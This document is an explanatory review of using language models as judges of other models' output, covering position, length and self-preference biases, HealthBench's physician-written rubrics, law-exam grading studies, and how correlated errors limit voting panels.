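The swap test has a judge compare the same two answers twice, in opposite orders. One of Zheng and colleagues' examples uses two answers, here called X and Y, to a question about business etiquette in Japan.

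| Order | GPT-4's choice | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|
| X, then Y | X | More detailed, and covers dress code and language |
| Y, then X | Y | More detailed, and covers titles, eye contact and communication style |

GPT-4 picked the first answer both times. Each explanation accurately describes the chosen answer, so a developer who read only one would have no reason to doubt the verdict.

For a systematic test, the researchers had GPT-3.5 answer each question twice and asked three judges to compare the two answers.

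| Judge | Same verdict in both orders | Favoured the first answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 65% | 30% |
| GPT-3.5 | 46% | 50% |
| Claude-v1 | 24% | 75% |

This was a hard test, since even people could not always tell the answers apart. When GPT-4 compared GPT-3.5 with the much weaker LLaMA-13B, it was consistent on 99% of pairs. It was also more consistent on maths and coding questions (86%) than on writing questions (42%).

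Suppose the shop's old and new assistants are equally good, and the judge picks whichever reply comes first on 30% of 200 complaints. If the new assistant's reply always comes first, it wins those 60 comparisons and half of the other 140, for a win rate of 65%. Randomising the order brings the expected win rate back to 50% without extra judgments. Zheng and colleagues instead judged each pair in both orders and counted a win only if the verdicts matched. Each assistant would then get 70 wins, with 60 ties. This method takes twice as many judgments but also shows how often the order decided the verdict.

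Newer judges still have this bias when the answers are close in quality. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four judges compare summaries of science articles without allowing ties. The judges picked the same position in both orders on 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the judge and the prompt layout. They usually favoured the summary next to the article, which was the first one if the article came before the summaries and the second if it came after.

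Prompt layout may explain why other studies disagree about the direction of the bias. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini mostly favoured the first answer on 21 of 29 questions. In *BayesJudge* (2026), it favoured the second answer in 83% of the cases where its verdict depended on the order. A developer therefore has to run the swap test with their own prompt instead of correcting for a published estimate of the judge's position bias. Zarei and colleagues found that letting the judge answer "equal" and adding a reflection step cut disagreement between the two orders by 44% to 65%.

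*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) found almost no position bias in five judges, but it tested them on pairs of identical answers. Even the 2023 judges called identical answers a tie, and they still favoured one position when the answers were merely similar. The paper's results on mitigation are more useful. The best method combined swapping the order of the answers with a rubric and step-by-step reasoning. On 400 MT-Bench comparisons, ties included, it raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with people by 11.5 points. The cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash gained 7.5 points and reached 71%, at about a tenth of a cent per comparison.

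### Length and formatting

To test for length bias, Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 reword the list without adding anything, and put the reworded list before the original one. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each preferred the padded answer in 21 of the 23 cases, while GPT-4 preferred it in two.

Two studies from 2026 disagree about whether judges still favor longer answers. Norman and colleagues measured the correlation between the difference in length and the judge's verdict on real MT-Bench answers. It was below 0.011 for all 21 judges, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Soumik used pairs in which one answer was an expanded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long, and an unbiased judge should have called a tie. Soumik's score is the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one. Five judges appear in both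 studies.

| Judge | Correlation with length (Norman and colleagues) | Preference for the longer answer (Soumik) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.001 | +0.44 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.003 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.001 | +0.24 |
| GPT-4o | 0.003 | −0.04 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.004 | −0.12 |

Soumik's pairs are better evidence about length itself, because the content within each pair is meant to be equivalent. The near-zero correlations are surprising because better real answers are often longer, so even an unbiased judge's ratings would show some correlation with length. Norman and colleagues used a single prompt and warn against concluding that length bias is solved.

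The surest remedy is to compare answers of equal length. In Zarei and colleagues' study, the longer summary at first won 74% of decided comparisons. When they used a word counter to send back any summary that missed its target length, that share fell to 57%. A shop can't do this if its two assistants naturally write replies of different lengths, but it can adjust for length statistically, as Chatbot Arena does.

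Formatting had a larger effect than length in Soumik's tests. Four of the five judges strongly preferred an answer with headings and lists to plain prose with the same content. On a sample of 30 such pairs, they chose the formatted version 73% to 97% of the time, while two human readers averaged 57%. A developer can strip the formatting before judging, unless customers will see it and care about it.

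### Preference for a model's own text

GPT-4 gave its own answers a 10% higher win rate than human voters did, and Claude-v1 gave its own a 25% higher win rate, while GPT-3.5 did not favour itself. Zheng and colleagues had too little data to conclude that either model was biased. A judge may also rate its own answers highly because they are good, so a fair test for bias needs an independent measure of quality. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore subtracts trusted reference scores from the scores a judge gives its own answers.

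Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, used criteria that a program can check, such as whether an answer contains no commas. They looked only at criteria that an answer had failed, and counted how often the judge wrongly passed it:

self-preference ratio = share of its own failures that the judge passes / share of unrelated models' failures that it passes

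A judge that passes 12% of its own failed answers and 8% of other models' has a ratio of 1.5. On a test of following instructions, 11 of 12 judges had ratios above 1, but only two were clearly above what chance could produce. On programming problems, GPT-5's ratio was about 20, which is less serious than it sounds because GPT-5 judged 97% of the criteria correctly. Self-preference was considerably stronger when judges compared two answers than when they checked one answer against criteria.

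Some models underrate their own answers. In *UDA* (2025), judges' bias toward their own answers ranged from −38% to +90% on one set of prompts. Hiding the models' names removed only about 8% of the bias in *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers. A better precaution is to choose a judge from a different family than the models it grades. If both versions of the shop's assistant use the same model, the bias should help both about equally, so it matters mainly when the shop is thinking of switching models.

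### Answers the judge could not produce itself

A model that can't solve a problem has trouble recognising the right answer, and GPT-4 sometimes misgraded answers even to problems it could solve. One question asked for the total price of five books at $20, three at $30 and two at $45, which is $280. The two answers it had to grade were $115 and $295. GPT-4 correctly worked out $100, $90 and $90, but added them to $295 and marked that answer correct. When asked the question separately, it answered $280.

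Zheng and colleagues tried three prompts on ten maths questions, each judged in both orders. A failure means that GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer.

| Prompt | Failures |
|---|---|
| Compare the two answers | 14 of 20 |
| Solve the problem first, then compare | 6 of 20 |
| Compare with GPT-4's own solution, written without seeing the answers | 3 of 20 |

Solving the problem first was less effective because GPT-4 sometimes copied a mistake from the answers in front of it.

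None of these prompts helps when a problem is too hard for the judge. *JudgeBench* (2024) tests this with difficult pairs of answers, one of which is objectively correct. A GPT-4o judge picked the correct one only 57% of the time, barely better than guessing. In Norman and colleagues' 2026 tests, GPT-4o scored 67% and the two best judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, scored 96%. The best judges have therefore almost overcome this weakness on problems of that difficulty, though cheap ones have not. It will presumably persist on problems that the best models still get wrong.

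Judges do better when they have the correct answer. In *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025), 54 models and three human experts compared nearly 2,000 answers with reference answers. The experts agreed with one another at a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.80, and the best models agreed with the experts at 0.81. A complaint has no single reference reply, but the shop can give the judge the order record. Without it, the judge can't determine that there was no courier strike.

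### An audit of 21 judges

Norman and colleagues collected about 541,000 verdicts in March and April 2026. Besides MT-Bench and JudgeBench, they used RewardBench, a set of answer pairs in which people had marked one as better. These are the results for five of the judges.

| Judge | Kappa on MT-Bench (rank) | Kappa on JudgeBench (rank) | Repeatability on MT-Bench | Verdicts that changed with the order on MT-Bench |
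|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.51 (1st) | 0.84 (2nd) | 0.977 | 4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.47 (5th) | 0.28 (20th) | 0.954 | 8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.44 (14th) | 0.58 (12th) | 0.988 | 12% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.43 (17th) | 0.72 (5th) | 0.888 | 18% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.41 (18th) | 0.29 (19th) | 0.992 | 19% |

Kappa on MT-Bench was 33 to 41 points below raw agreement, probably in large part because of ties. If the three possible verdicts were about equally common, Gemini 3.1 Pro's kappa of 0.51 would mean it agreed with people on about 67% of all comparisons. By the same calculation, GPT-4's 66% agreement in 2023 would be a kappa of 0.49, and the 63% agreement between two experts would be 0.45. The drop therefore shows that people often disagree about MT-Bench answers, which quoting 85% hides. It isn't evidence that these judges are worse than people. On RewardBench, where one answer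 in each pair is marked as better, the average drop was only 10 points.

The judges' ranks changed a great deal between benchmarks. The paper's abstract gives the largest shift as 14 places, but in its full table Llama 3.3 70B fell 15, from 5th on MT-Bench to 20th on JudgeBench. Many of the MT-Bench ranks mean little, because all 21 kappas lie within 13.5 points of each other. Neighbours are about 0.7 points apart on average, and each kappa has a standard error of about 1.4. But Llama's fall is too large to be noise. It did fairly well on MT-Bench, which tests whether a judge shares people's preferences, but badly on JudgeBench, which tests whether a judge can tell which answer is correct.

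Qwen 3 8B, the highly repeatable judge with a strong position bias, gave the first answer a share of wins 19 points from 50%. This figure is hard to interpret because part of it probably reflects how the audit counted ties. Without ties, a judge that changed its verdict on 19% of pairs could shift the share by at most 9.5 points. The share of changed verdicts is clearer, and it rose to 37% for Qwen on JudgeBench. It can also be used to find judges whose biases cancel out. MiniMax M2.7 gave the first answer a share of wins only 2 points from 50%, yet it changed its verdict almost as often as Qwen. Some of those changes were random, since MiniMax was also less repeatable.

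Norman and colleagues recommend that developers report kappa, swap the order of the answers, repeat each verdict at least three times and test the judge on two different kinds of benchmark.

### Which people the judge agrees with

All of these agreement figures treat the human verdicts as the standard, but another group of people might have given different verdicts. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, compared one judge, Qwen2.5-32B, with two groups who had rated the same 1,600 summaries. The summaries came from 16 systems that had each summarised the same 100 news articles. Three experts and five crowdworkers had scored every summary from 1 to 5 for coherence, factual consistency, fluency and relevance.

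| Ratings compared | Correlation across the four qualities |
|---|---|
| Judge and experts | 0.43 to 0.61 |
| Judge and crowdworkers | 0.03 to 0.07 |
| Experts and crowdworkers | 0.01 to 0.07 |
| One crowdworker and the other four | 0.61 to 0.63 |

The crowdworkers agreed with one another too well to have been careless. The experts predicted the crowdworkers' scores no better than the judge did, so the problem wasn't a weak judge either. Narayanan also tried smaller models from the same family. From the smallest model to one 64 times its size, average correlation with the experts rose from 0.13 to 0.55, but correlation with the crowdworkers never exceeded about 0.05.

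The two groups seem to have responded to different things. The system that wrote a summary accounted for 18% to 34% of the variation in the experts' scores, but only about 1% in the crowdworkers', no more than chance would produce. The crowdworkers' scores depended more on the article, so all 16 summaries of one article tended to get similar scores, which are little help in choosing between the systems.

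Narayanan doesn't claim that the experts were right. The experts rated in two rounds and could see one another's first scores in the second, while the crowdworkers rated once and anonymously, so the procedure may explain some of the difference. The comparison also covers only one set of summaries. On Chatbot Arena, the crowd's votes agreed well with those of experts.

Still, a developer could truthfully report this judge's average correlation with human ratings as either 0.55 or 0.04. Neither number means much unless the developer also says who the people were and how they rated. The 85% from 2023 measures how well GPT-4 matched mostly graduate students on general chatbot answers. If the shop wants to know whether a judge agrees with its complaints manager, she will have to grade some replies.

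## HealthBench: doctors write the marking criteria and a model applies them

On MT-Bench, the judge model picks the better answer by its own standard of quality, which is partly why length and position can sway it. On HealthBench, a test of medical advice that OpenAI released in May 2025, doctors decide in advance what a good answer to each question should contain, and a model only checks whether a given answer contains it.

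### How an answer gets its score

HealthBench has 5,000 conversations about health. According to *Medmarks* (2026), a language model wrote most of them, and 262 physicians from 60 countries then wrote a separate rubric for each. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a similar test in Chinese, reports that HealthBench has 48,562 criteria in total, with a median of 11 per conversation. Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) quote one that gives 7 points for stating that antibiotics do not treat viral infections, and another that takes away 8 for recommending a double dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, after a missed dose.

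The grading model, GPT-4.1 in OpenAI's version, gets the conversation, the answer and a single criterion, and returns "met" or "not met". It repeats this for every criterion. The score, as Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, a public reimplementation of the test, explains, is

score = points of all the criteria met / total of the positive points

Suppose a man who takes warfarin writes that he forgot last night's tablet. The penalty below comes from HealthBench, and the other three criteria are invented.

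| Criterion | Points | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells him to take tonight's dose at the usual time | 7 | Met | Met |
| Tells him to note the missed dose and inform his clinic | 5 | Not met | Met |
| Lists warning signs that need urgent care | 4 | Not met | Met |
| Recommends a double dose | −8 | Not met | Met |
| Score | | 7/16 = 44% | 8/16 = 50% |

Answer B could cause serious bleeding, yet it scores higher than the short, safe answer because the points it earns for thoroughness outweigh the penalty. FrontierCode avoids this problem by giving a change a score of zero if it fails any blocker. ClinConsensus gives no credit to answers that meet too few of its 30 criteria, but Answer B would still get credit because it covers so much.

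The points are also open to dispute. With a penalty of 10 instead of 8, Answer B would score 38% and lose. *GAPS* (2025) criticises HealthBench because physicians chose and weighted the criteria without a stated link to medical evidence. *GAPS* derives its criteria from clinical guidelines instead.

Short answers do badly on HealthBench, where 39% of criteria concern completeness and 33% accuracy. According to Inspect Evals, physicians who answered without AI scored 13%, while those who could use OpenAI's models of April 2025 scored 48%, about the same as the models alone (49%). The unaided physicians' low score probably reflects omissions more than errors. Agnoli and colleagues found a similar pattern when they applied the rubrics to the AI summaries above Google's search results, which earned 54% of the points for accuracy but 22% of those for completeness. More worryingly, where a rubric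 penalized a specific inaccurate or harmful claim, 22% of the summaries contained it.

### How well the grader agrees with doctors

To check the grader, OpenAI collected 60,896 physician verdicts on whether an answer met a criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports that two physicians usually judged each item and that they disagreed on 22.5% of items.

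OpenAI measured agreement with a statistic called macro-F1. For each verdict, F1 is the number of items to which both graders gave that verdict, divided by the average number to which each of them gave it. Macro-F1 is the mean of the F1 for "met" and the F1 for "not met". Physicians marked 77% of items as met. If two of them grade 2,000 items and disagree on 450, both mark 1,315 as met and 235 as not met, so

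F1 for "met" = 1,315 / 1,540 = 0.85

F1 for "not met" = 235 / 460 = 0.51

macro-F1 = (0.85 + 0.51) / 2 = 0.68

A grader who randomly marked 77% of items as met would score 0.50. When Agnoli and colleagues repeated the check on 3,000 items, physicians scored 0.681 against one another and GPT-4.1 scored 0.707 against the physicians. In *MeditronFO* (2026), the smaller open model Gemma-4-31B also scored slightly higher than the physicians, with 0.698 compared to their 0.672.

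The grader therefore agrees with a doctor about as well as another doctor does, but this is a fairly low standard. By the calculation above, when one doctor marks a criterion as not met, the other agrees only about half the time. The check also covers just 34 general criteria that OpenAI reuses across conversations. It doesn't cover the tens of thousands of criteria that doctors wrote for individual conversations, although those that name a specific fact are probably easier to apply.

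Borgohain and Mariathas found that differences in physicians' strictness accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts. Physicians disagreed on 28% of items when the conversation was ambiguous or lacked information, but on only 13% when the medicine itself was uncertain, the same share as when nothing was uncertain. Test writers could therefore reduce disagreement by supplying the missing facts, but probably only slightly, since this kind of uncertainty explains only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. Some of the rest may come from individual physicians' inconsistency, which can't be measured because no physician graded the same item twice.

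Model judges had done worse in an earlier study without written criteria. For *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024) asked ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists to compare pairs of answers to 25 questions in their field, and had GPT-4 do the same.

| | Dietetics | Mental health |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and specialists | 64% | 60% |
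| GPT-4, told to act as an expert, and specialists | 68% | 64% |
| Specialists with one another | 75% | 72% |

The expert instruction raised agreement by 4 percentage points. GPT-4's explanations favoured detail and overlooked harmful advice, while the specialists preferred answers that a client could easily follow. HealthBench's grader has closed the gap with human agreement, but the written criteria may not be the only reason. The grader, GPT-4.1, is a newer model than GPT-4, and giving yes-or-no verdicts is a different task from choosing between answers. *iRULER* (2026) provides a closer comparison, because it had a model score essays with and without a rubric. The model's agreement with two experienced teachers was 0.88 with the rubric and 0.76 without, measured by a version of kappa that gives partial credit for near misses.

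### Changing the grader or the wording

A HealthBench score depends on which model grades the responses. Inspect Evals re-ran three models on samples of 250 conversations, using the cheap GPT-4o-mini as the grader. HealthBench Hard is a subset of 1,000 difficult conversations.

| Model | Full set, OpenAI | Full set, re-run | Hard, OpenAI | Hard, re-run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52% | 46.6% | 19% | 24.3% |
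| o1 | 42% | 39.8% | 8% | 18.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35% | 38.7% | 2% | 20.5% |

The re-run scores have standard errors of about 2 points, so sampling can't explain Claude's 18-point rise on the hard set. Gemini's scores also come from a newer version of the model. The weaker grader brought the models' scores closer together, as expected if it makes more mistakes in both directions. Two strong graders agreed much more closely in *Health-SCORE* (2026), where GPT-4.1 and o3 graded the same answers and differed by less than a point on each of five qualities. *MeditronFO* found that the effect of changing the grader varied with the type of criterion, so no single correction can remove it, and scores from different graders shouldn't be ranked together.

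OpenAI released HealthBench Professional in 2026, alongside a version of ChatGPT for clinicians. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.4 outperformed doctors who had unlimited time and web access, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. The test has 525 conversations and 1,135 criteria, about two per conversation, so the wording of each criterion matters a lot.

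Dixit and Hosseini (2026), in *Are We Grading Properly?*, tested how much scores change when criteria that bundle several items are split. If a criterion gives 6 points for naming at least one of three warning signs, an answer that names one sign gets all 6. If the rubric instead lists each sign separately for 2 points, the same answer gets 2. Splitting every bundle, including those that required all of the listed items, lowered the scores of six models by 0.6 to 2.9 points but left their order unchanged. Either wording may be right, since one warning sign may be all the patient needs. A clinician has to decide which wording to use because the grading model can't.

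### Marking law exams

Law is a harder test of this division of labour because examiners also grade the reasoning, and they often disagree about it. *BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer et al., 2026) cites an experiment in which 23 graders marked the same 15 German law exams. On a scale of 0 to 18, the highest and lowest grades for an answer were 6.5 points apart on average.

For their own study, Nagl and colleagues chose 45 solutions to 15 exam problems. People wrote a third of the solutions unaided and a third with AI, and models wrote the rest. Three reviewers graded each solution without knowing who wrote it, and the person who set the problem graded it too. The main model judge, GPT-5.4-mini, had a reference solution and used the same ten-part rubric as the reviewers.

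The judge's average score was within 0.01 points of the reviewers' average on a 100-point scale, because scores that were too high cancelled out those that were too low. For a single solution, it missed the reviewers' average by 10.8 points on average. Such a judge can be good enough to compare groups of solutions, but a student near the pass mark of 50 could easily get the wrong result. Human grading isn't reliable for that student either, because the three reviewers' grades for a solution were typically 24 points apart from highest to lowest.

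Nagl and colleagues then tested whether the judge could replace a reviewer. For each reviewer, they checked whether the judge's grades came about as close to the other reviewers' grades as that reviewer's did, with some leeway for the judge. A judge passes if it succeeds against at least half of the reviewers. On human-written solutions, GPT-5.4-mini succeeded against three of the five. When the researchers used the problem-setter's grade as the standard instead, the judge again succeeded against three of the five on human-written solutions, but against none on model-written ones.

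These results are very uncertain because there were so few reviewers and only 15 model-written solutions. The 95% confidence interval for the judge's 60% success rate runs from 15% to 95%. Still, all six judges tested did worse on model-written solutions than on human-written ones, and a benchmark for models contains mostly model-written solutions. A developer who checks a judge only on human work may therefore trust it too much.

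Examiners can disagree sharply when the marking rules don't cover a case, as happened with answers from the Thai bar exam. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026) gave three examiners and 26 language models the same 15 answers, along with the official rules and a reference answer. The examiners and models largely agreed on ten answers. The other five were answers to a question about company directors, and some candidates reached the right conclusion without citing the decisive section of the law. The rules give a correct conclusion 7 or 8 points if the reasoning is good and at most 1 if it is unusable, but they don't specify which score applies when that section is missing. Two examiners gave such answers 6 to 8 points and the third gave 1 or 2.

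Of the 26 models, 22 scored these answers in or near the majority's range, and none reproduced the stricter reading. Three leading models agreed with one another much more closely than the examiners did, at 0.77 against 0.36 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa that works for more than two graders. An exam board that used only the models would see consistent marks and might never notice the gap in its rules. Choosing the judge that agrees best with the examiners would not help, because a judge that follows the majority reading will always agree with more of them. The majority here was also only two of three examiners, which is weak evidence of what most Thai examiners would do. The board would have to decide which reading to use, and the models could probably then apply its decision.

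In a Polish study, a model judge's assessments often diverged from those of an official committee. Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam*, tested GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and the Polish model Bielik on the exam for the National Appeal Chamber, which decides disputes over public contracts. The models did satisfactorily on the multiple-choice test, but none passed the written part, in which candidates draft a judgment.

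The researchers' trials on past exams were satisfactory, so the failure only became clear once the real committee graded the models' work. Karp and colleagues describe a model judge's task as assessing how far an answer reflects the features of a reference answer. A draft judgment can resemble the reference in most respects but cite the wrong provision, which may make it useless.

### What written criteria catch and miss

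Written criteria help most when they give the grader a fact to look for. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) found that when judges had the official answer to an exam question, the choice of judge accounted for only 0.2% of the variation in scores. Removing the detailed criteria but keeping the official answer made no measurable difference. When the researchers removed the official answer as well, the grades became unreliable and too high. So a cheap model may grade well enough if an expert has supplied the facts.

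A specific rubric misses errors its writer did not foresee. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) had o3 answer 500 HealthBench questions, then had another model make copies of the answers with one clinical error in each, such as a wrong dose. Clinical reviewers examined a sample, and in 80% of their assessments they said the error would change the diagnosis or treatment. Yet the most common result was the same score for both versions.

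Farrow and colleagues calculated how often the original scored higher, counting each tie as half. The result on HealthBench was 0.599, where 0.5 is chance. If w is the share of pairs in which the original scored higher, t the share of ties and l the share in which it scored lower, then

w + t/2 = 0.599 and w + t + l = 1, so w − l = 2 × 0.599 − 1 ≈ 0.20

The original therefore scored higher only 20 percentage points more often than it scored lower. On HealthBench Professional, which has far fewer criteria per conversation, the result was close to chance. Rubrics worked best for errors that doctors expect, such as advice to wait when a patient needs urgent care. They worked badly for wrong doses and wrong cut-off values, even though the reviewers agreed that these matter. A physician can write a criterion for the correct dose of one drug but can't list every wrong number an answer might contain.

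A general criterion such as "contains no false medical statements" would cover all these errors, but the grader would then need its own medical knowledge. In a comment reprinted in OrthoAtlanta's *OpenAI Releases HealthBench Dataset to Test AI in Health Care*, Girish Nadkarni of the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai warned that a model grader "may hide errors shared by both model and grader". The shop's problem is easier, because a criterion requiring every claim to match the order record would catch other inventions besides the courier strike.

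Rewording criteria may not bring the grader closer to the experts either. In *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), clarifying the rubrics made model judges agree more with one another but not with people. *MA-Bench* (2026), a test of operational planning, therefore accepts a judge only if its kappa with the experts' majority verdict is at least as high as the experts' average kappa with one another. The chosen judge scored 0.54, and the experts averaged 0.43. This standard is somewhat lenient, because a majority verdict is usually easier to match than an individual's.

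Farrow and colleagues also tried checking each claim in an answer against web searches. In 380 pairs where the rubric had given both versions the same score, the search method flagged about 78% of the planted errors. But it flagged at least one claim in 55% of the original answers, and nobody checked how many of those claims were wrong. A clinic could use such a method to choose which claims a doctor should check, but not to reject answers automatically.

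## Panels of cheaper models that vote

In HealthBench, one model checks every criterion, so each of that model's mistakes directly affects the score. A panel has several models judge the same output and combines their verdicts by vote or average. People hoped that small models would be cheap enough to run together and that models from different companies would make different mistakes. Small models are cheap and often good enough, but their mistakes are much more alike than hoped.

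### The original panel

Most later work on panels cites *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024). The researchers, at the AI company Cohere, compared GPT-4, the usual judge at the time, with a panel of Cohere's Command R, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and OpenAI's GPT-3.5.

On factual questions, each judge saw a reference answer and marked a model's answer correct or incorrect, and the majority decided. On ArenaHard, a set of difficult prompts from Chatbot Arena, the judges gave scores from 1 to 5. The three judges often gave three different scores, so the researchers averaged them. These are the kappas with human annotators on three sets of factual questions.

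| Judge | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.627 | 0.841 | 0.830 |
| Command R | 0.734 | 0.902 | 0.815 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.749 | 0.894 | 0.873 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.726 | 0.859 | 0.833 |
| Panel | 0.763 | 0.906 | 0.867 |

The panel's ranking of models on the Arena prompts was also closer to the site's voters' ranking than GPT-4's was, with a correlation of 0.917 compared with 0.817. The panel cost seven to eight times less than GPT-4.

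Voting contributed little to the results on factual questions. On Natural Questions, the panel's kappa was 0.136 higher than GPT-4's, but Haiku's alone was 0.122 higher, and on HotpotQA Haiku beat the panel. GPT-4 did badly partly because of its prompt. Verga and colleagues suspected that it was using its own knowledge instead of just comparing the two answers, and when they told it not to overthink, its kappa on Natural Questions rose to 0.725. Voting did more to limit favouritism. On one set of questions, each model in the panel got its most inflated score when it judged itself, and pooling the verdicts reduced this bias.

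### What independent votes would add

Suppose three judges are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently. The majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896

Voting would thus cut the error rate from 20% to 10.4%. Nine such judges would be right 98% of the time.

Now suppose the judges are checking the shop's replies to complaints, and the same replies mislead all of them. Each judge is right on 95% of three quarters of the replies. The other quarter contain something plausible but false, such as the courier strike, and each judge is right on only 35% of those. Each judge is still right on 80% of all replies.

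| Judges voting | Right, if mistakes are independent | Right, if the same replies mislead every judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| 3 | 89.6% | 81.5% |
| 9 | 98.0% | 79.3% |

When judges share mistakes, a panel of three scores only 1.5 points higher than a single judge, and a panel of nine scores slightly lower. When most judges are wrong about a reply, a larger panel is more likely to reach the wrong verdict.

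A formula from survey statistics expresses the loss as a number of votes. If each vote has variance v and every pair of votes has correlation r, the average of n votes has variance (v/n) × (1 + (n − 1)r). The average of m independent votes has variance v/m. Setting the two equal gives

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

At r = 0.5, nine judges are equivalent to 9/5, or 1.8, independent votes, and no panel can exceed 1/r, or 2, however many judges it has. In the example with the misleading replies, r is about 0.42 and nine judges are equivalent to about 2.1 independent votes. The formula describes how much random error an average removes, so it doesn't directly give the panel's accuracy.

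### How often models make the same mistakes

Kohli (2026) measured the correlations between the errors of nine models from seven developers in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. The models read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and their most common label counted as correct. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so their nine votes were worth only 2.18 independent ones. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened on fewer than one pair.

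Kohli repeated the test on three other sets and calculated how well a panel with the same individual error rates would do if its members voted independently.

| Task | Nine judges | Best single judge | Independent judges (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs (MNLI) | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| Choosing the likelier explanation (AlphaNLI) | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
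| Choosing the better answer (RewardBench) | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

People disagree on many of the sentence pairs, but this disagreement explained only 7% to 14% of the panel's shortfall on the first set, so most of the shortfall has another cause. Even on the pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were worth only 2.67 votes.

A unanimous verdict is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. On the first set, the nine judges agreed on 319 pairs and were wrong on 9.1% of them. Disagreement can still show a developer which judge to check before relying on it. In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (DeShong, Kannan and colleagues, 2026), five models judged an AI coach for dental hygiene students, and one flagged invented facts that no other judge found.

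Choosing models from different companies helps only a little. In Kohli's test, the average correlation was only about 0.05 higher for pairs from the same company than for other pairs, and the most correlated pair, at 0.60, was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which come from different companies. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found similar overlap on multiple-choice questions. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. Among 349 models on another, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that mistakes become more similar as models improve, so a panel of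 stronger models may be more accurate without being more independent.

Adding more models doesn't solve the problem either. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but voting can't identify which one. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) found by a similar calculation that even 32 judges were worth only about two votes.

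They also improved panels by starting with the five or seven most accurate judges and replacing up to two with models that made different mistakes. This made the panels 25% to 56% more diverse by their measure and 0.1 to 1.1 points more accurate, although the replacements ranked 15th or lower in individual accuracy. The gain is small, and finding the right replacements requires outputs that people have already labelled.

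### Asking one model several times

A cheaper alternative is to give one judge the same output several times and combine its verdicts. Repetition reduces the random part of a judge's error but not its bias. If a judge catches the invented courier strike only 20% of the time, a majority of nine runs will catch it 2% of the time.

Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, measured how strongly a judge's errors correlate across repeated runs on deliberately misleading answer pairs. The correlations were 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 judges, so five votes were worth barely more than one. The smallest Qwen3 judge was right 46.3% of the time with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. MiniMax judges had correlations of 0.66 to 0.71, which makes five votes worth about 1.3 independent votes.

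Repeated scoring looks much more effective in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (Lail and Markham, 2026). Judges scored four answers to each question from 1 to 10, and were counted as correct only if the right answer got the highest score. Averaging eight scores per answer instead of using one raised accuracy by 9.8 points for GPT-5.4, 14.4 for GPT-5.4 mini and 19.1 for GPT-5.4 nano. Averaging three scores gave most of the gain.

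However, a tie for first place counted as a mistake, and averaging several scores makes ties rarer. GPT-5.4's tie rate fell from 20.4% with one score to 4.5% with eight, while its accuracy rose from 71.7% to 81.5%. If every tie was between two answers, one of them right, and a coin toss decided, accuracy would be about 82% with one score and 84% with eight. The real improvement in judgement may therefore be as small as 2 points. Finer scores are still useful to a developer who has to pick one answer.

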